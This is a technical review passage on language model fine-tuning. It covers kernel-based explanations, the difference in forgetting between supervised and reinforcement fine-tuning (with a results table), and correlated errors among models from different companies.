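Kernel theory seems well suited to fine-tuning. The pretrained model already performs many tasks fairly well, so its weights may need to move only slightly, and all runs can start from exactly the same function. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig et al., 2022) used this idea to investigate why fine-tuning a model with over 100 million weights on a few dozen examples does not cause overfitting.

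"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" studies models that fill in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible". If the pretrained model is wide enough to do this almost perfectly from the start, fine-tuning has little left to change, and the model's gradients can stay nearly constant. A model with a new, untrained output layer cannot do the task from the start. Across 14 language tasks, kernel predictions worked well only with a meaningful prompt, and in those cases the kernel often also described how fine-tuning proceeded.

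Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for the early steps of Adam, which depend mainly on the signs of the gradients:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_wf(x;w_0)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_wf(x';w_0)\big).$$

If each step uses one example and the model has a single output, the size of the loss gradient then doesn't affect the update, so two losses that push the output in the same direction produce the same step.

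Later work tries to enforce kernel behaviour. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, penalise the distance from the pretrained weights, with strength $\lambda$. For squared loss, they prove that

$$\|w_t-w_0\|\le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The bound never exceeds $C/\lambda$, while without a penalty it grows in proportion to training time. However, their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised version still grows with training time, so it does not determine the function at the end of a long run. They also note that Malladi and colleagues' own results include cases where fine-tuning is not close to linear.

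*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks empirically for lazy training in LLaMA-3-8B, in support of a kernel theory of the model's output layer. Overall, the evidence supports kernel behaviour in some fine-tuning runs, but not as a general rule.

Even a constant kernel would not make SFT and online RL learn the same function, because SFT trains on a fixed set of responses while online RL trains on responses the current model generates. Kernel theory is therefore more useful for comparing two losses on one labelled dataset.

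### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

SFT and RL can share an optimum. If the example responses come from $\pi^*$, the SFT loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ plus a constant, while RL with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Both are lowest at $\pi=\pi^*$. In practice, the examples usually come from people or another model, so SFT has a different target.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the effect of this choice. Their SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average reward. The table gives the accuracy gained on the trained task and the average accuracy lost on other tasks, in percentage points:

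| Gain / loss | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

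After training on general knowledge, the two Llama models' accuracies differed by only 3.5 points on that task but by an average of 38.7 points on the others. Only one of the models must therefore have been right on at least 38.7% of the questions in those other tasks, on average.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern and proposed that RL converges to whichever solution to the new task is closest to the original model. They prove this for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for others. The proof assumes that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks.

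In their toy task, a small network sees an image of a digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity. Suppose the original network gives an image of an even digit probabilities of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "8" and 0.4 for odd digits. The closest fully correct solution keeps the ratio between "4" and "8", giving them 0.83 and 0.17. Training on an SFT dataset that always labels such images "8" would also lead to perfect accuracy, but it would move the network much further from the original, with a KL divergence of 2.3 instead of 0.5.

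The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy task and 71% in language models. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original network caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. The responses used in training therefore seem to affect forgetting more than the form of the loss does.

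Chen and colleagues also attribute the difference to training on the model's own current responses. Removing the KL penalty from RL usually had little effect, and SFT caused little forgetting when the model generated new examples before each pass. But KL divergence did not always predict forgetting. SFT on correct responses from the original model caused substantial forgetting, although in Shenfeld and colleagues' theory such responses represent the closest correct solution. Repeated training on a finite sample may push the model beyond that solution. Both papers measure how far each model moves from the original, not how often the two fine-tuned models give the same response.

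RL can partly reverse the effects of earlier SFT. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv et al., 2025) trained a Llama model on an arithmetic card game and tested it with changed card values. Accuracy with the changed values peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and recovered to 15.4% after RL.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen-3-8B pairs of numbers from an unknown function and asked it to predict the output for a new input. They fine-tuned it on smooth functions using either SFT or GRPO, where the GRPO reward fell as the numerical error grew. Both methods brought the error on new smooth functions closer to that of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was given the process used to generate the functions.

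Akata and colleagues scored predictions by their likelihood under several Gaussian processes. On rough functions, GRPO improved these scores about as much as it did on smooth ones, while SFT tended to make them worse than the original model's. The researchers call this only "some evidence" that RL generalises better, and their score has a known bias towards rough functions. The objectives also have different optima here, since cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the whole distribution of noisy outputs, while the numerical reward is highest when it always predicts the median.

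### Errors shared by separately developed models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though they do not share starting weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On four-option questions, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement was substantial, and it was higher for more accurate models and those with shared characteristics. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The companies had not disclosed any direct relationship.

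*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts of real events. Across 568 questions, the correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

The paper contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable when events are hard to predict. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. We therefore can't tell from the correlations how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from the questions. We also can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the companies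 may have used overlapping data and similar training methods.
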